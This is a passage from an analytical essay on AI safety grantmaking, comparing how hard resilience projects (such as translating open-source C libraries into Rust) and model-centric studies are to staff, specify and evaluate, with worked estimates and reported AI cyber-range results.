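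Alexander's list makes it plausible that tens of millions of dollars could have gone out quickly to existing organisations. Muehlhauser partly conceded this, since slow reassessment and a long queue both result from having too few staff. But when an organisation's extra work falls below Coefficient's standard, Coefficient holds the money because it expects to find something better, and more staff would help only if they found it. A shortage of grantmakers therefore explains only some of the unspent money.

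Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, made a rough estimate of grantmakers' workload. He extrapolated from earlier estimates to about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and assumed 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each. At ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would handle about three organisations, some of which need little more than a grant renewal. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need a grant.

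A Coefficient grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, because some people think that includes nearly everybody. He added that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

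His ratio does suggest that existing organisations alone can't keep 50 grantmakers busy. If investigating a large grant takes the hours assumed earlier, and other duties take a third of their time, as Hazell guessed they had taken of his, the 50 could investigate more than 500 large grants a year. The field's 1,400 people would make up only 140 organisations of ten, so the grantmakers would have time for all of them even if they turned down two proposals out of three. The ratio leaves out the months it can take to find a founder for a new organisation.

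The case for hiring many more grantmakers therefore depends on whether creating organisations works. Aaron Scher made this point in a July comment on the post. He thought the field had plenty of money and too few strong applicants, and that a funder in that position might do better to stop hiring and send its staff to work on projects. Before joining Coefficient, he would want much more evidence that the founders it recruits succeed. Muehlhauser had reported "strong success" without listing the organisations. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, which may be true but means outsiders can't check them.

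Another commenter, who posts as Buhl, asked why Coefficient didn't investigate each grant less rigorously instead of hiring more investigators. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already less demanding than a year earlier. Coefficient Giving has since described changes that support his view. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took Coefficient 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

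New staff may explain some of that increase, but faster decisions and bigger grants must explain a good part of it. So Buhl was right that a funder can give out much more money without a matching increase in staff. It is too early to know whether the faster grants were as good as the slower ones. Coefficient still says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it expects to keep rejecting good proposals so it can focus on its most important bets. People whose good proposals are rejected may reasonably doubt that projects are scarce.

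Some of the angriest comments were about Coefficient's own recruitment. Muehlhauser had written that it was extending the application deadline because too few people had applied. In June a commenter posted a rejection email for these jobs, with a figure of more than 1,500 applicants. Muehlhauser had explained that hiring rounds often end with too few people above Coefficient's bar, and that it keeps the bar high partly because managers have little time. Another commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that Coefficient should hire more managers. The email shows that plenty of people want to be grantmakers, and that Coefficient is short of people it considers ready. It doesn't disprove the shortage, because most of the 1,500 may have been unsuitable.

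Donors' preferences also limit how many people funders employ. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy donors want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff, but can usually have only two of the three. He advised the OpenAI Foundation not to be afraid of hiring. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, put its size in 2025 at about a tenth of the Gates Foundation's. Coefficient has about 180 staff and the Gates Foundation has one or two thousand, so by that standard Coefficient wasn't thinly staffed overall, at least until it set out to triple its AI giving in a year.

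### Are resilience proposals scarcer than model-centric ones?

None of these funders compared resilience proposals with model-centric ones, and public comparisons seem to be rare. The belief that good resilience proposals are scarcer than good model-centric ones is largely an inference, and the evidence is mixed.

Muehlhauser's examples of missing projects all concern AI developers and their models. He wanted a credible scorecard of AI companies, better monitoring of models' written reasoning, technology for verifying compliance with AI agreements, and more specialised outside auditors. None of these would do much to help a hospital under cyberattack. Funders evidently lack founders for important work on AI developers and their models too, and nothing specific to resilience can explain that shortage.

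Coefficient's largest grants suggest that model-centric research has an advantage. Its biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI models that people can't fully trust. Coefficient mentioned no resilience grant of similar size when it announced these. Most of Scott Alexander's five organisations also test models or train researchers. Some people in model-centric research are well enough known for a funder to trust them with very large sums. But funders may just value their work more, and the computing for alignment research can be expensive.

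Coefficient's giving totals look better for resilience. Its AI giving rose from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, about six times as much. Its biosecurity giving rose over the same period from $30 million to more than $150 million, more than five times as much, with part of 2026 still to come. If good biosecurity proposals had been much harder to find, that programme would probably have grown more slowly. But it started small, and a programme can also grow by paying more for each project. Biosecurity is also one of the better-established parts of resilience, so its growth is a poor guide to how easily a funder could find projects to prepare emergency services or courts for AI.

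Zaremba argued that society would need "entirely new fields of expertise", which suggests a shortage of experts in the long run. He also called for more independent institutions to evaluate the safety of models. He has not publicly complained of too few proposals, and he wrote that the Foundation was finalising its $130 million of resilience grants a few months after starting work.

### Why resilience has few recognised leaders

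Leaders for resilience projects are harder to find than leaders for projects on testing models. For model testing, a funder can read the published papers, ask researchers whom they recommend, and look through the alumni of training programmes such as MATS. But the person who knows how to keep a city's water running by hand when the control system fails probably works for the water company. She may have twenty years' experience and no publications, and she is unlikely to call her job AI resilience. She also has a salary and a pension to lose if she leaves to run a project on a two-year grant.

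Resilience needs many people from outside AI safety. In 2025 Coefficient's biosecurity team advertised for experts in manufacturing and logistics, global health specialists and policymakers to carry out a plan for protecting most of the population in an extreme pandemic. Many of these people already have high standing in their own professions, but an AI safety grantmaker may never have heard of them.

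Funders' habit of recruiting within their own networks makes this worse. In its rejection email, Coefficient told applicants that the strongest candidates had meaningful earlier experience in AI safety, biosecurity or nearby fields. That is a sensible preference, but it means new grantmakers will tend to know the same people as the old ones. Muehlhauser said that many of his team's successful founders came from outside its immediate networks, which suggests that funders can reach beyond their networks if they put in the time.

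In 2025 the former head of an AI policy advocacy group checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He was looking for experience in philanthropy outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and found six people with some. One had spent a decade in a senior post that was probably mostly fundraising, three had worked at mainstream non-profits for a few years, and two had held brief jobs that seemed unrelated to grants. Nobody appeared to have been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation.

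He had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, which scored applications against published criteria. He complained that AI safety funders mostly judged AI governance applications informally, so applicants couldn't tell what a funder expected a grant to achieve. A hospital manager used to public grants with published scoring would probably find this especially confusing.

The census has limits. Its author was unhappy with how donors had treated his own group, although he sent the five funders a draft and reported that their corrections didn't affect his main point. Online profiles can be incomplete or out of date, and Coefficient has hired more people since. He also counted experience of making grants rather than knowledge of a subject, so he would not have counted a former hospital security chief who had never made a grant, even though she could be very good at judging a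 plan to protect hospitals.

He also did not cover grantmakers in biosecurity, where the situation is somewhat different. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient's biosecurity programme, has a doctorate in zoology and went through a biosecurity leadership scheme at Johns Hopkins, according to Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. He was also director of research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism, so he knew the subject but came from much the same network.

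The census left out the OpenAI Foundation. Zaremba, who leads its resilience programme, came from OpenAI, which he co-founded. He knows a great deal about AI models, but his programme also has to judge air-cleaning equipment and research on children. How well it does so will depend largely on whom he hires and consults.

Most funders don't know how to evaluate AI projects, Chung (2025) wrote in *Why Funders Freeze on AI* after several years of conversations with funders and non-profit leaders. He was writing about charities that want to use AI, but funders would face a similar difficulty with a plan to defend a county's hospitals against AI-assisted attacks. A health foundation might know the hospitals well but not how serious the threat is, while an AI safety funder might understand the threat but not know whether the hospitals' overworked IT staff could carry out the plan.

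Funders could get the knowledge they lack from part-time outside reviewers. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked how much AI safety funders use such reviewers, which he called the standard way to relieve this kind of bottleneck. Funders can also let outsiders choose the grants. Manifund, an online grant platform, lets people called regrantors choose grants independently, and it can make a grant within days, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. A resilience funder could offer either role to a retired water engineer or a hospital's head of security. Neither would have to give up a job, and both would probably know colleagues who could lead a project.

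## Why is a resilience project harder to specify than a study of a model?

Many resilience projects are hard to specify because they work only if people outside the project change what they do, whereas a study of a model can be complete once the researchers publish a result. Comparing two proposals line by line shows how much this matters. One comes from a 2025 call for technical AI safety research, and the other is a plan to remove a common kind of security flaw from widely used software. Some of the engineering in the software plan is easier to specify than open questions about AI models.

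### Measuring a rare failure

*A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which could be that short partly because the funder had already written up the questions. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, sets out what many kinds of proposal must include and which earlier papers they could build on. Open Philanthropy counted about a hundred example projects across all the areas.

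One area concerns failures too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten million requests. A developer who tests it a million times will probably see no dangerous answers, but users who send it a hundred million requests a day will get about ten daily.

The obvious way to measure the failure rate is to run the model *N* times and count the failures. If the true rate is *p*, the typical error, as a share of that rate, is about 1/√(*Np*). Reducing the error to 10% requires about a hundred failures, or about a billion runs if the model fails once in ten million.

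Researchers have two main shortcuts. In importance sampling, they test more of the inputs likely to cause failures, then correct for this by weighting each failure on an input *x* by *p(x)/q(x)*, where *p(x)* is the input's normal probability and *q(x)* is its probability in the test. In activation extrapolation, they record the numbers inside the model while it handles ordinary inputs, and estimate from their pattern how likely an extreme combination would be. Wu and Hilton, who set out the problem, found that importance sampling did better. Open Philanthropy most wanted to improve activation extrapolation, because it might still work on failures too rare for importance sampling to find.

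Open Philanthropy also suggested how to check the answer. The researcher picks a failure common enough to measure directly, say one that occurs once in 100,000 runs, and runs the model ten million times to find the true rate. The researcher then tries each shortcut with far fewer runs and compares its estimate with the true rate.

Other areas have similarly definite tests. Researchers working on "unlearning" try to make a model forget dangerous facts. To test this, Open Philanthropy wanted them to give an attacker the model's weights and some of the removed facts, and see whether the attacker could recover the rest. If the attacker succeeds, the model hadn't forgotten them.

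So much of the project was already specified before an applicant started. Open Philanthropy admitted that its choice of areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew. Such a study is therefore easy to specify partly because of the effort that the funder, its advisers and earlier researchers had put in, and a funder could put similar effort into resilience.

### The Great Refactor

In August 2025, IFP published *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry's plan to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030. They propose using AI to translate software libraries (code that other programs reuse) from C and C++ into Rust. They cite an estimate that about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code come from mistakes in handling memory.

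The best-known of these mistakes is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014. A computer could check that a server was still connected by sending it a short message and the message's length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the length was correct, so an attacker could send one letter, give its length as 64,000, and get back the letter followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. A Rust program would normally stop rather than read past the end of the message.

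In 2017, researchers reported memory flaws in Dnsmasq, a networking program found in many home routers, that let attackers run their own code. Dnsmasq had one main maintainer. OpenSSL had five core developers at the time of the Heartbleed bug. Heartbleed affected at least half a million servers and cost at least $500 million to clean up, according to an estimate cited by Bradley and Sastry.

Bradley and Sastry want a new, temporary non-profit to do the translation. It would look for libraries that a lot of other software depends on and that have few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation. Its staff would then translate the libraries with AI, check the results, and persuade maintainers and Linux distributors to adopt the translations.

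The budget is $98.15 million over five years. Staffing takes $69.9 million, which pays for 43 people, including 15 Rust engineers to check translations. Another $10 million funds grants to the people who maintain the libraries, $5 million goes to AI services, $5 million to outside security testing, and $8.25 million to rent, insurance and other overheads. Bradley and Sastry hoped that the US government would provide $50–75 million and that technology companies would pay 30–40% of the total.

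This is close to a well-specified project by the definition given earlier. But in January 2026, five months after publication, IFP reported only that Bradley had secured grants, of unstated size, from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding a non-profit. A daily.dev summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article lists securing the $100 million among the remaining challenges, and there seems to have been no public announcement of the funding since. In July, IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) still carried a series-wide notice that the projects "need people to build them".

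### The two proposals line by line

The study in this table is a typical project that would have fit the 2025 call. Its cost and length are the ranges Open Philanthropy gave for grants and for single projects.

| | Study of rare failures | The Great Refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Estimating how often a model does something too rare to see in testing | Memory flaws in widely used open-source software |
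| Method | Try shortcuts on failures whose true rate is known | Translate libraries with AI, then test and review them |
| Who must cooperate | Nobody outside the team, if anyone can download the model | Maintainers, Linux distributors, and everyone who installs the software |
| Cost | $50,000 to $5 million | $98 million |
| Time | Six months to two years | Five years |
| Finished product | A method, and its error on known cases | 100 million lines of safer code in use |
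| Way of failing | The method does no better than existing ones | The code works but few people adopt it |

Some of the contrast is due to size. The Great Refactor would cost more than twice what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on all 21 areas. A proposal to translate a single library would look much more like the study.

Bradley and Sastry say that reviewing translations now takes more time than producing them, and they want experts to review the output as a final check. At full size, though, fifteen Rust engineers working 1,600 hours a year for five years would each have to review more than 800 lines an hour. Nobody can review security software closely at that speed, so machines would have to do most of the checking. Bradley and Sastry plan to build automatic checks, but a funder can't tell from the budget how good those checks must be before the engineers can skip a line.

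Even "translate this program" can mean different things. In a security conference keynote, Wallach (2026) gave the example of a small C program that greets the user by name and can crash if nobody supplies one. A faithful translation would crash too, whereas a well-written Rust version would print the greeting with a blank name. The second is better software, but an existing script may rely on the old behaviour.

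A similar choice arises in larger projects. The developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used AI in 2026 to translate it into Rust from Zig, another language that leaves much of the memory handling to the programmer. They kept the new code close to the old so that they could check it easily, according to Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní*. Bradley and Sastry want code that is also better organised and pleasant to maintain. That may help adoption, but it makes the new version harder to compare with the original, so a contract would have to state whether easy maintenance or easy comparison matters more.

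### Getting other people to use it

A volunteer who has maintained a C library for twenty years may not know Rust, and may not want to maintain code that an AI model wrote. If she refuses the translation, the non-profit can publish it separately, but then it has to persuade everyone who uses her version to switch. After a distributor switches, hospitals and factories still have to install the update. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that critical infrastructure often runs old software because its operators fear disrupting stable systems, and that their plan doesn't directly solve this.

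They did budget for adoption. About $7 million would cover the pay and benefits of five staff working on relations with developers, and $10 million would go to maintainers as grants. The total of $17 million is more than three times the sum for AI services. But the amount of adoption work depends more on the number of libraries than on the number of lines. If the average library had 50,000 lines, the project would have to win over the maintainers of 2,000 libraries, with about two and a half days of staff time and $5,000 for each library. That might be enough for a small library with an enthusiastic maintainer, but it is very little if the maintainer needs persuading.

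Some security tools do get adopted. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit, developed a memory-safe version of sudo, the command that gives a Linux user an administrator's powers. ISRG (2026) reported that this version became the default in Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, in late 2025. The group was still building its tools in 2023, so getting one important program adopted took two years or more. It was still looking for potential adopters for Rustls, its encryption library. Its address-lookup software was closer to full use, but that was in the group's own infrastructure, where it didn't have to persuade an outsider.

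Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that Ubuntu's new Rust tools drew 44 security advisories, none of them for memory bugs. Maintainers have a reason to switch, because the translation removed the flaws it was meant to remove, but also a reason to hesitate, because the new code had plenty of others.

A study of rare failures also depends on other people, because it makes nobody safer until an AI developer uses its method and acts on the findings. But researchers and funders usually accept a published method as a finished product and leave its use to someone else. A funder could likewise treat a translated library as finished once it passes its tests. That would make the project much easier to specify, but the funder might pay for software that nobody installs.

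### Finding the right experts

The Great Refactor needs AI engineers, Rust programmers, security specialists, experts in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should), and people who get on well with volunteers. A study of rare failures may need only two or three researchers with a strong background in theory.

This makes the resilience project more expensive and harder to staff, but not much harder to specify, because Bradley and Sastry could list the posts and salaries. The plan is harder to judge, since a funder who understands the AI tools may know little about Linux distributors. The hospital plans discussed earlier have a similar problem.

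Needing several kinds of expertise would make a project even harder to specify if the experts also had to agree on its aim. For instance, a plan to keep a region's hospitals open during a cyberattack would involve doctors, network engineers and emergency planners, who may disagree about which services to save first. In The Great Refactor, by contrast, everyone can at least agree that a software library shouldn't leak passwords.

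### Nobody owns the problem, and several companies are working on it

Thousands of companies may depend on the same free library. If one of them pays to rewrite it, all the others benefit, so each has a reason to wait. Bradley and Sastry therefore doubt that the market will solve the problem by itself.

This also leaves the project without a customer who can say what they want. A power company that replaces its control software can choose the system and sign off the work, but nobody has the authority to decide for open-source software in general whether an encryption library should come before a Bluetooth driver. Bradley and Sastry leave the choice to the new organisation, advised by a board drawn from US security agencies and industry. Their criteria are sensible, but a funder would learn much more about what it was buying from a list of the first fifty libraries.

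Meanwhile, companies and governments have started on parts of the problem. Google's security team used AI to replace giflib, an old C library for reading images, with a Rust version (InfoQ, *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing*, 2026). Code that reads files is one of the areas where Bradley and Sastry wanted to begin. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites to coordinate repairs to critical open-source software, with backing from AI companies, banks and security firms (Lagonsin, *Linux Foundation launches Akrites to fix open source flaws*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI agreed to give $600,000 through the Rust Foundation, partly to support Rust's maintainers (Rust Foundation, 2026).

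The funder of The Great Refactor would have to estimate how much of the rewriting would happen anyway. If other people would have rewritten 40% of the chosen code by 2030, the $98 million would buy only 60 million additional lines, and the cost per additional line would rise from 98 cents to $1.63. The non-profit could avoid some of the overlap by choosing libraries that no large company cares about, but it would have to keep checking because companies don't usually publish their plans.

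Other people's work can also make the project cheaper. For example, The Great Refactor's staff could use the open-source tool described in Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*. The tool was built for DARPA's translation programme and uses language models to turn C into safe Rust.

Model-centric research has the same problem, since AI companies study their own models. In one area of its call, on training small models to reason in plain language, Open Philanthropy required applicants to go beyond what commercial researchers already had reason to do. A resilience funder could write a similar condition, but it would be harder to check because banks and defence agencies, as well as a few AI companies, could be doing the same work.

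### The threat and the tools both change

The summary on daily.dev describes AI tools that could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines, with human oversight. A few months later, Bun's developers translated 535,000 lines in 11 days, for $165,000. Bradley and Sastry had expected rapid progress and advised against spending much on specialised translation tools that better models would soon make unnecessary. Their schedule now looks cautious, at least for the translation itself, but their AI budget may be too small. Unless prices fall, 100 million lines at Bun's cost per line would cost about $31 million, six times what they allowed for AI services.

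Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project could save $2 billion. They assume that attackers, who have the same models as defenders, exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million each, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. The expected cost of one vulnerability is therefore 0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000. Memory flaws make up 70% of vulnerabilities, so the 100 million lines would need to contain about 100,000 vulnerabilities in total for the project to save about $2 billion.

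If AI helped attackers exploit 1% of vulnerabilities instead, the expected cost of each would rise to $51,000 and the savings would nearly double. But defenders might use AI to find and repair most of the flaws in the old C code, in which case translating it would save much less. Attackers may also switch to tricking employees, as Bradley and Sastry expect some to do. The project's value could therefore nearly double or mostly disappear within its five years, even if the staff did everything they had promised.

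Studies of models also go out of date. Open Philanthropy expected new models to master many of the tests it was funding. But a six-month study has less time to become outdated than a five-year programme, and researchers can try a good method for measuring rare failures on the next model. A resilience funder could get some of the same protection by reviewing the choice of libraries every year, which would mean deliberately leaving part of the plan unspecified.

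### Where resilience is easier

Founders Pledge argues that resilience is probably more tractable than prevention. One reason is that companies and states are racing to build more powerful AI, so stopping the deployment of a dangerous system will become harder. The other is that full prevention requires deep technical knowledge of AI, whereas resilience can build on existing ways of managing crises.

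The second reason is convincing for some projects. Hospitals already hold drills for power cuts, and a drill for an AI-assisted cyberattack could follow the same format. A funder could specify the scenario, participants, date and written review in a page. The reason is less convincing for other items on Founders Pledge's own list, such as shutting down a dangerous AI system quickly, because emergency services have no experience with an opponent that might copy itself elsewhere.

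Founders Pledge was also comparing resilience with the political struggle to keep dangerous systems out of use, which is much harder than studying a model. Resilience can be more tractable than winning that struggle and still be harder to specify than a study that estimates a model's failure rate.

Its $156,770 grant to CNAS is a good example of a small, bounded project. At the $200,000 per person-year assumed earlier, it pays for about nine months of one researcher's time. CNAS has a definite subject and audience, and can finish the project by delivering its recommendations. This is partly because the grant doesn't cover getting them adopted. If the aim were for the US government to have a working plan for AI incidents, several agencies would have to agree, and nobody could promise that for $156,770.

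Founders Pledge made five more grants in the first half of 2026, and those with the clearest end points funded work on testing models. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results and $200,000 for a team to spend six months measuring how models manipulate people. Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, received $301,600 to run standing groups that help about 130 organisations respond together to events such as a major model release. That work may well be valuable, but it has no natural end point. Five grants from one funder are weak evidence, though they fit the pattern in the two proposals.

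Resilience has its clearest advantage in engineering. Someone who translates a library already has a working version to compare with the new one. Google's team used differential fuzzing, which means feeding both versions large numbers of generated inputs and comparing the outputs. Like the brute-force runs in the study of rare failures, this gave the team an answer to check against. People still had to oversee the AI translations, and no set of inputs covers everything, but the task is clear enough for an outsider to pick up.

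Experienced programmers look for tasks where the code is fairly self-contained and has extensive tests. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) describes how Andreas Kling, who leads the web browser project Ladybird, began its move to Rust with parts of the JavaScript engine that fit this description. Much of the world's old code is neither self-contained nor extensively tested.

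Many questions in alignment are much less well specified than translating an image library, because they have nothing comparable to check against. Open Philanthropy was not confident that any existing technique would keep working on AI systems far more capable than people, and it invited entirely new approaches without being able to describe a good one. It also warned that it might lack the expertise to judge which proposals for designing more understandable models were useful and which were misguided. Even researchers who study the inside of existing models disagree about what counts as evidence.

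### Which parts are hard to specify

The hard parts of a resilience project are choosing what to protect, getting people to adopt the result, and keeping it going after the grant ends. Building a tool is usually easier if there is a working system or a known answer to test it against, and a study or drill is usually easier if it has a definite audience and date. In DNA screening, for example, a programmer can test software that recognises dangerous sequences against a list of known ones. It is much harder to specify how to get a supplier in another country to use the software, or what the supplier should do about a customer who seems slightly suspicious.

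A funder that liked The Great Refactor but thought a $98 million investment was too uncertain could start with one library. The grant could pay a team to translate it, compare the two versions and hire outsiders to attack the new one. Before work began, the team could ask the library's maintainer and one Linux distributor what evidence would persuade them to switch, and write their answers into the plan. The maintainer and distributor might still refuse, but the funder would know who had made the decision and what evidence they had asked for.

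## How could a funder tell whether a resilience grant worked?

A funder that pays to prevent a rare disaster will probably see no disaster, whether or not the grant helped. It has to judge the grant by things it can observe more often, such as how quickly hospitals install security updates or how soon a laboratory notices a new virus. Any of these measures can improve while people stay just as exposed to the disaster, so the funder needs to know how its chosen measure could be misleading.

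### What ten quiet years would prove

Suppose a kind of catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a project may have halved that to 1%. If the project made no difference, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If it halved the risk, the probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore only 1.11 times as likely if the project worked. A funder who began with even odds that it had worked would be about 53% sure after ten such years.

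Waiting longer hardly helps, because it would take about 227 years without a catastrophe to favour success by ten to one. A catastrophe would be slightly stronger evidence, but still far from proof that the project had failed. It is twice as likely in any given year if the project failed, so a funder who began at even odds would be left with a one-in-three chance that the project had worked.

A grant's effect is much easier to measure when the harm is frequent. If a region's hospitals suffer 40 serious intrusions a year and a project halves that to 20, the change should be visible within a year, since chance alone would typically move a count of 40 by only about six. The funder would also want figures from similar hospitals outside the project, in case attackers were targeting hospitals less in general. But these frequent intrusions may have little in common with one that would shut down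 every hospital at once.

### An estimate that can reverse the verdict

A funder still has to decide whether a project is worth its cost. A simple estimate of the yearly benefit is

*fall in yearly probability × loss if the catastrophe happens × chance that people adopt the result*

With invented figures, a project that would cut the yearly probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points, and has a 20% chance of adoption, is worth 0.001 × $100 billion × 0.2 = $20 million a year. If the fall in probability is ten times smaller, the benefit is $2 million a year. For a grant of $5 million, the difference decides whether the funder should pay:

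| Fall in yearly probability | Yearly benefit | Result if the benefit lasts one year | Result if it lasts three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $20 million | $15 million gain | $55 million gain |
| 0.025 percentage points | $5 million | Breaks even | $10 million gain |
| 0.01 percentage points | $2 million | $3 million loss | $1 million gain |

Two sensible people's estimates of how much a grant reduced the probability of a disaster could easily differ by a factor of ten, and experience wouldn't settle which was right. If the risk started at 1% a year, it would take about 1,200 years without a disaster to favour the larger estimate by three to one, even if everyone had adopted the grant's result.

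The other numbers are easier to improve. Adoption by outsiders is hard to design for, but a funder can count it within a year or two. If a project has a 60% chance of adoption rather than 20%, the expected benefit rises from $2 million to $6 million, and the grant pays for itself in a year after all. The funder can also ask how long the benefit will last, which is probably longer for safer software than for a training course that staff forget. If there is an even chance that companies would have done the same work without the grant, every benefit in the table should be halved.

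### Cyber defence: time to patch

A funder can estimate how much a grant reduced the probability of a catastrophe by looking at the steps that come before one. In cyber defence this is difficult because nobody can directly measure how secure a system is. According to the National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), a review of unsolved problems in computer security, metrics good enough to predict or verify a system's security are "non-existent". Instead, organisations often hire people to attack their systems, but the results too often depend on the testers' skill and luck.

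Time to patch is one of the easier things to measure. It is the time between a supplier releasing a fix for a security flaw and an organisation installing it. In December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to find and deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A shorter time to patch gives attackers less time to exploit a publicly known flaw.

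A hospital with 1,000 computers might report that its median time to patch had fallen from three weeks to four hours. But if ten old scanners run software that the supplier no longer updates, the figures leave them out because there are no patches to time, even though an attacker may need only one of them. If attackers find a flaw before the supplier does, the figures also miss the first part of the time the hospital was exposed. A funder would learn more by asking which machines went longest without a fix and how many can't receive one.

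Measuring a grant by time to patch can also undervalue good work. The National Academies describe rapid patching as a crutch that makes up for flaws found after a system is built. The Great Refactor, the plan to translate old software into Rust, aims to leave fewer flaws to patch. It could make a hospital much safer without changing how fast the hospital installs updates.

### Cyber defence: the cost of an attack

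Attacker cost is the money or time someone would need to reach a particular target. It is a more direct measure than time to patch, since criminals have little reason to mount an attack that costs more than it earns. AI agents have made it easier to estimate, because a tester can use them to run the same attack many times and add up what the runs cost.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and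 GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one more run cut short by a technical problem.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run against the same network cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a 61% drop.

Using different models to test a network before and after a grant could badly mislead a funder. Suppose a grant doubles the cost of attacking a network, but the testers use GPT-6 Astra before the work and GPT-6.2 Astra afterwards. They would see the cost fall from $429 to $336, which is twice the $168 it costs to attack the original network with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the grant would look like a failure. To see the doubling, they would have to attack the old and new versions of the network with the same model.

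Doubling the cost may not matter much. An extra $168 won't deter a government, or a gang that expects a million-dollar ransom from a hospital. It matters more to criminals who attack thousands of small firms and make little from each. The $168 covers only the use of the model. A real attacker would also have to get access to the network, get round the safeguards on public models, and avoid or outrun any security team.

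The simulated network in AISI's test had automated protection, but nobody, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore warned that the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable team of defenders, or proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

A funder that compared projects using this kind of test would give no credit to one that pays people to watch a network at night, even though that project might stop many attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A team that could notice and shut out an intruder within ten hours would have had time to stop at least half of the runs, though not the fastest. A test with real defenders could show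 whether the team would have noticed the intruder.

Other features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than planned. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, didn't use cloud services. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could help the models do more. Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. So $168 is a poor estimate of what it costs to attack any particular hospital, but it is more useful for comparing two defences under the same conditions.

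A funder could test a security system by comparing real organisations that have it with others that don't. If forty hospitals wanted the system, the funder could draw lots to decide which twenty got it first, then hire one team to attack all forty without telling the team which hospitals had it. The testers' skill and luck would affect both groups about equally. This would be expensive, and all forty hospitals would have to agree to it, but the funder would learn far more than from twenty reports of successful installation.

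Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses cheaply. The AI Security Institute describes a project in which a model found a way for an ordinary user to access other users' data, for under £150 in model use. The number of weaknesses a project finds per pound would be a poor measure of whether a grant worked, because it would rise quickly without making anyone safer until someone fixed them.

### Biosecurity: detection and infection

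In biosecurity, a common aim is to detect outbreaks sooner. COVID-19 showed that raw figures for detection speed can easily mislead. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) counted the days from 31 December 2019 to each country's first confirmed case. It covered only the period up to 20 February 2020, when every first case outside China was linked to travel from China.

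Among countries that had reported a case by then, those most exposed to infected air passengers from China took a median of 28 days to report their first, while the next most exposed group took 41. Exposure explained about 63% of the variation between countries once Haider and colleagues left out Nepal, an outlier. Countries' scores for outbreak detection on a well-known preparedness index explained very little of the rest. Many countries seem to have found the virus early mainly because it reached them early.

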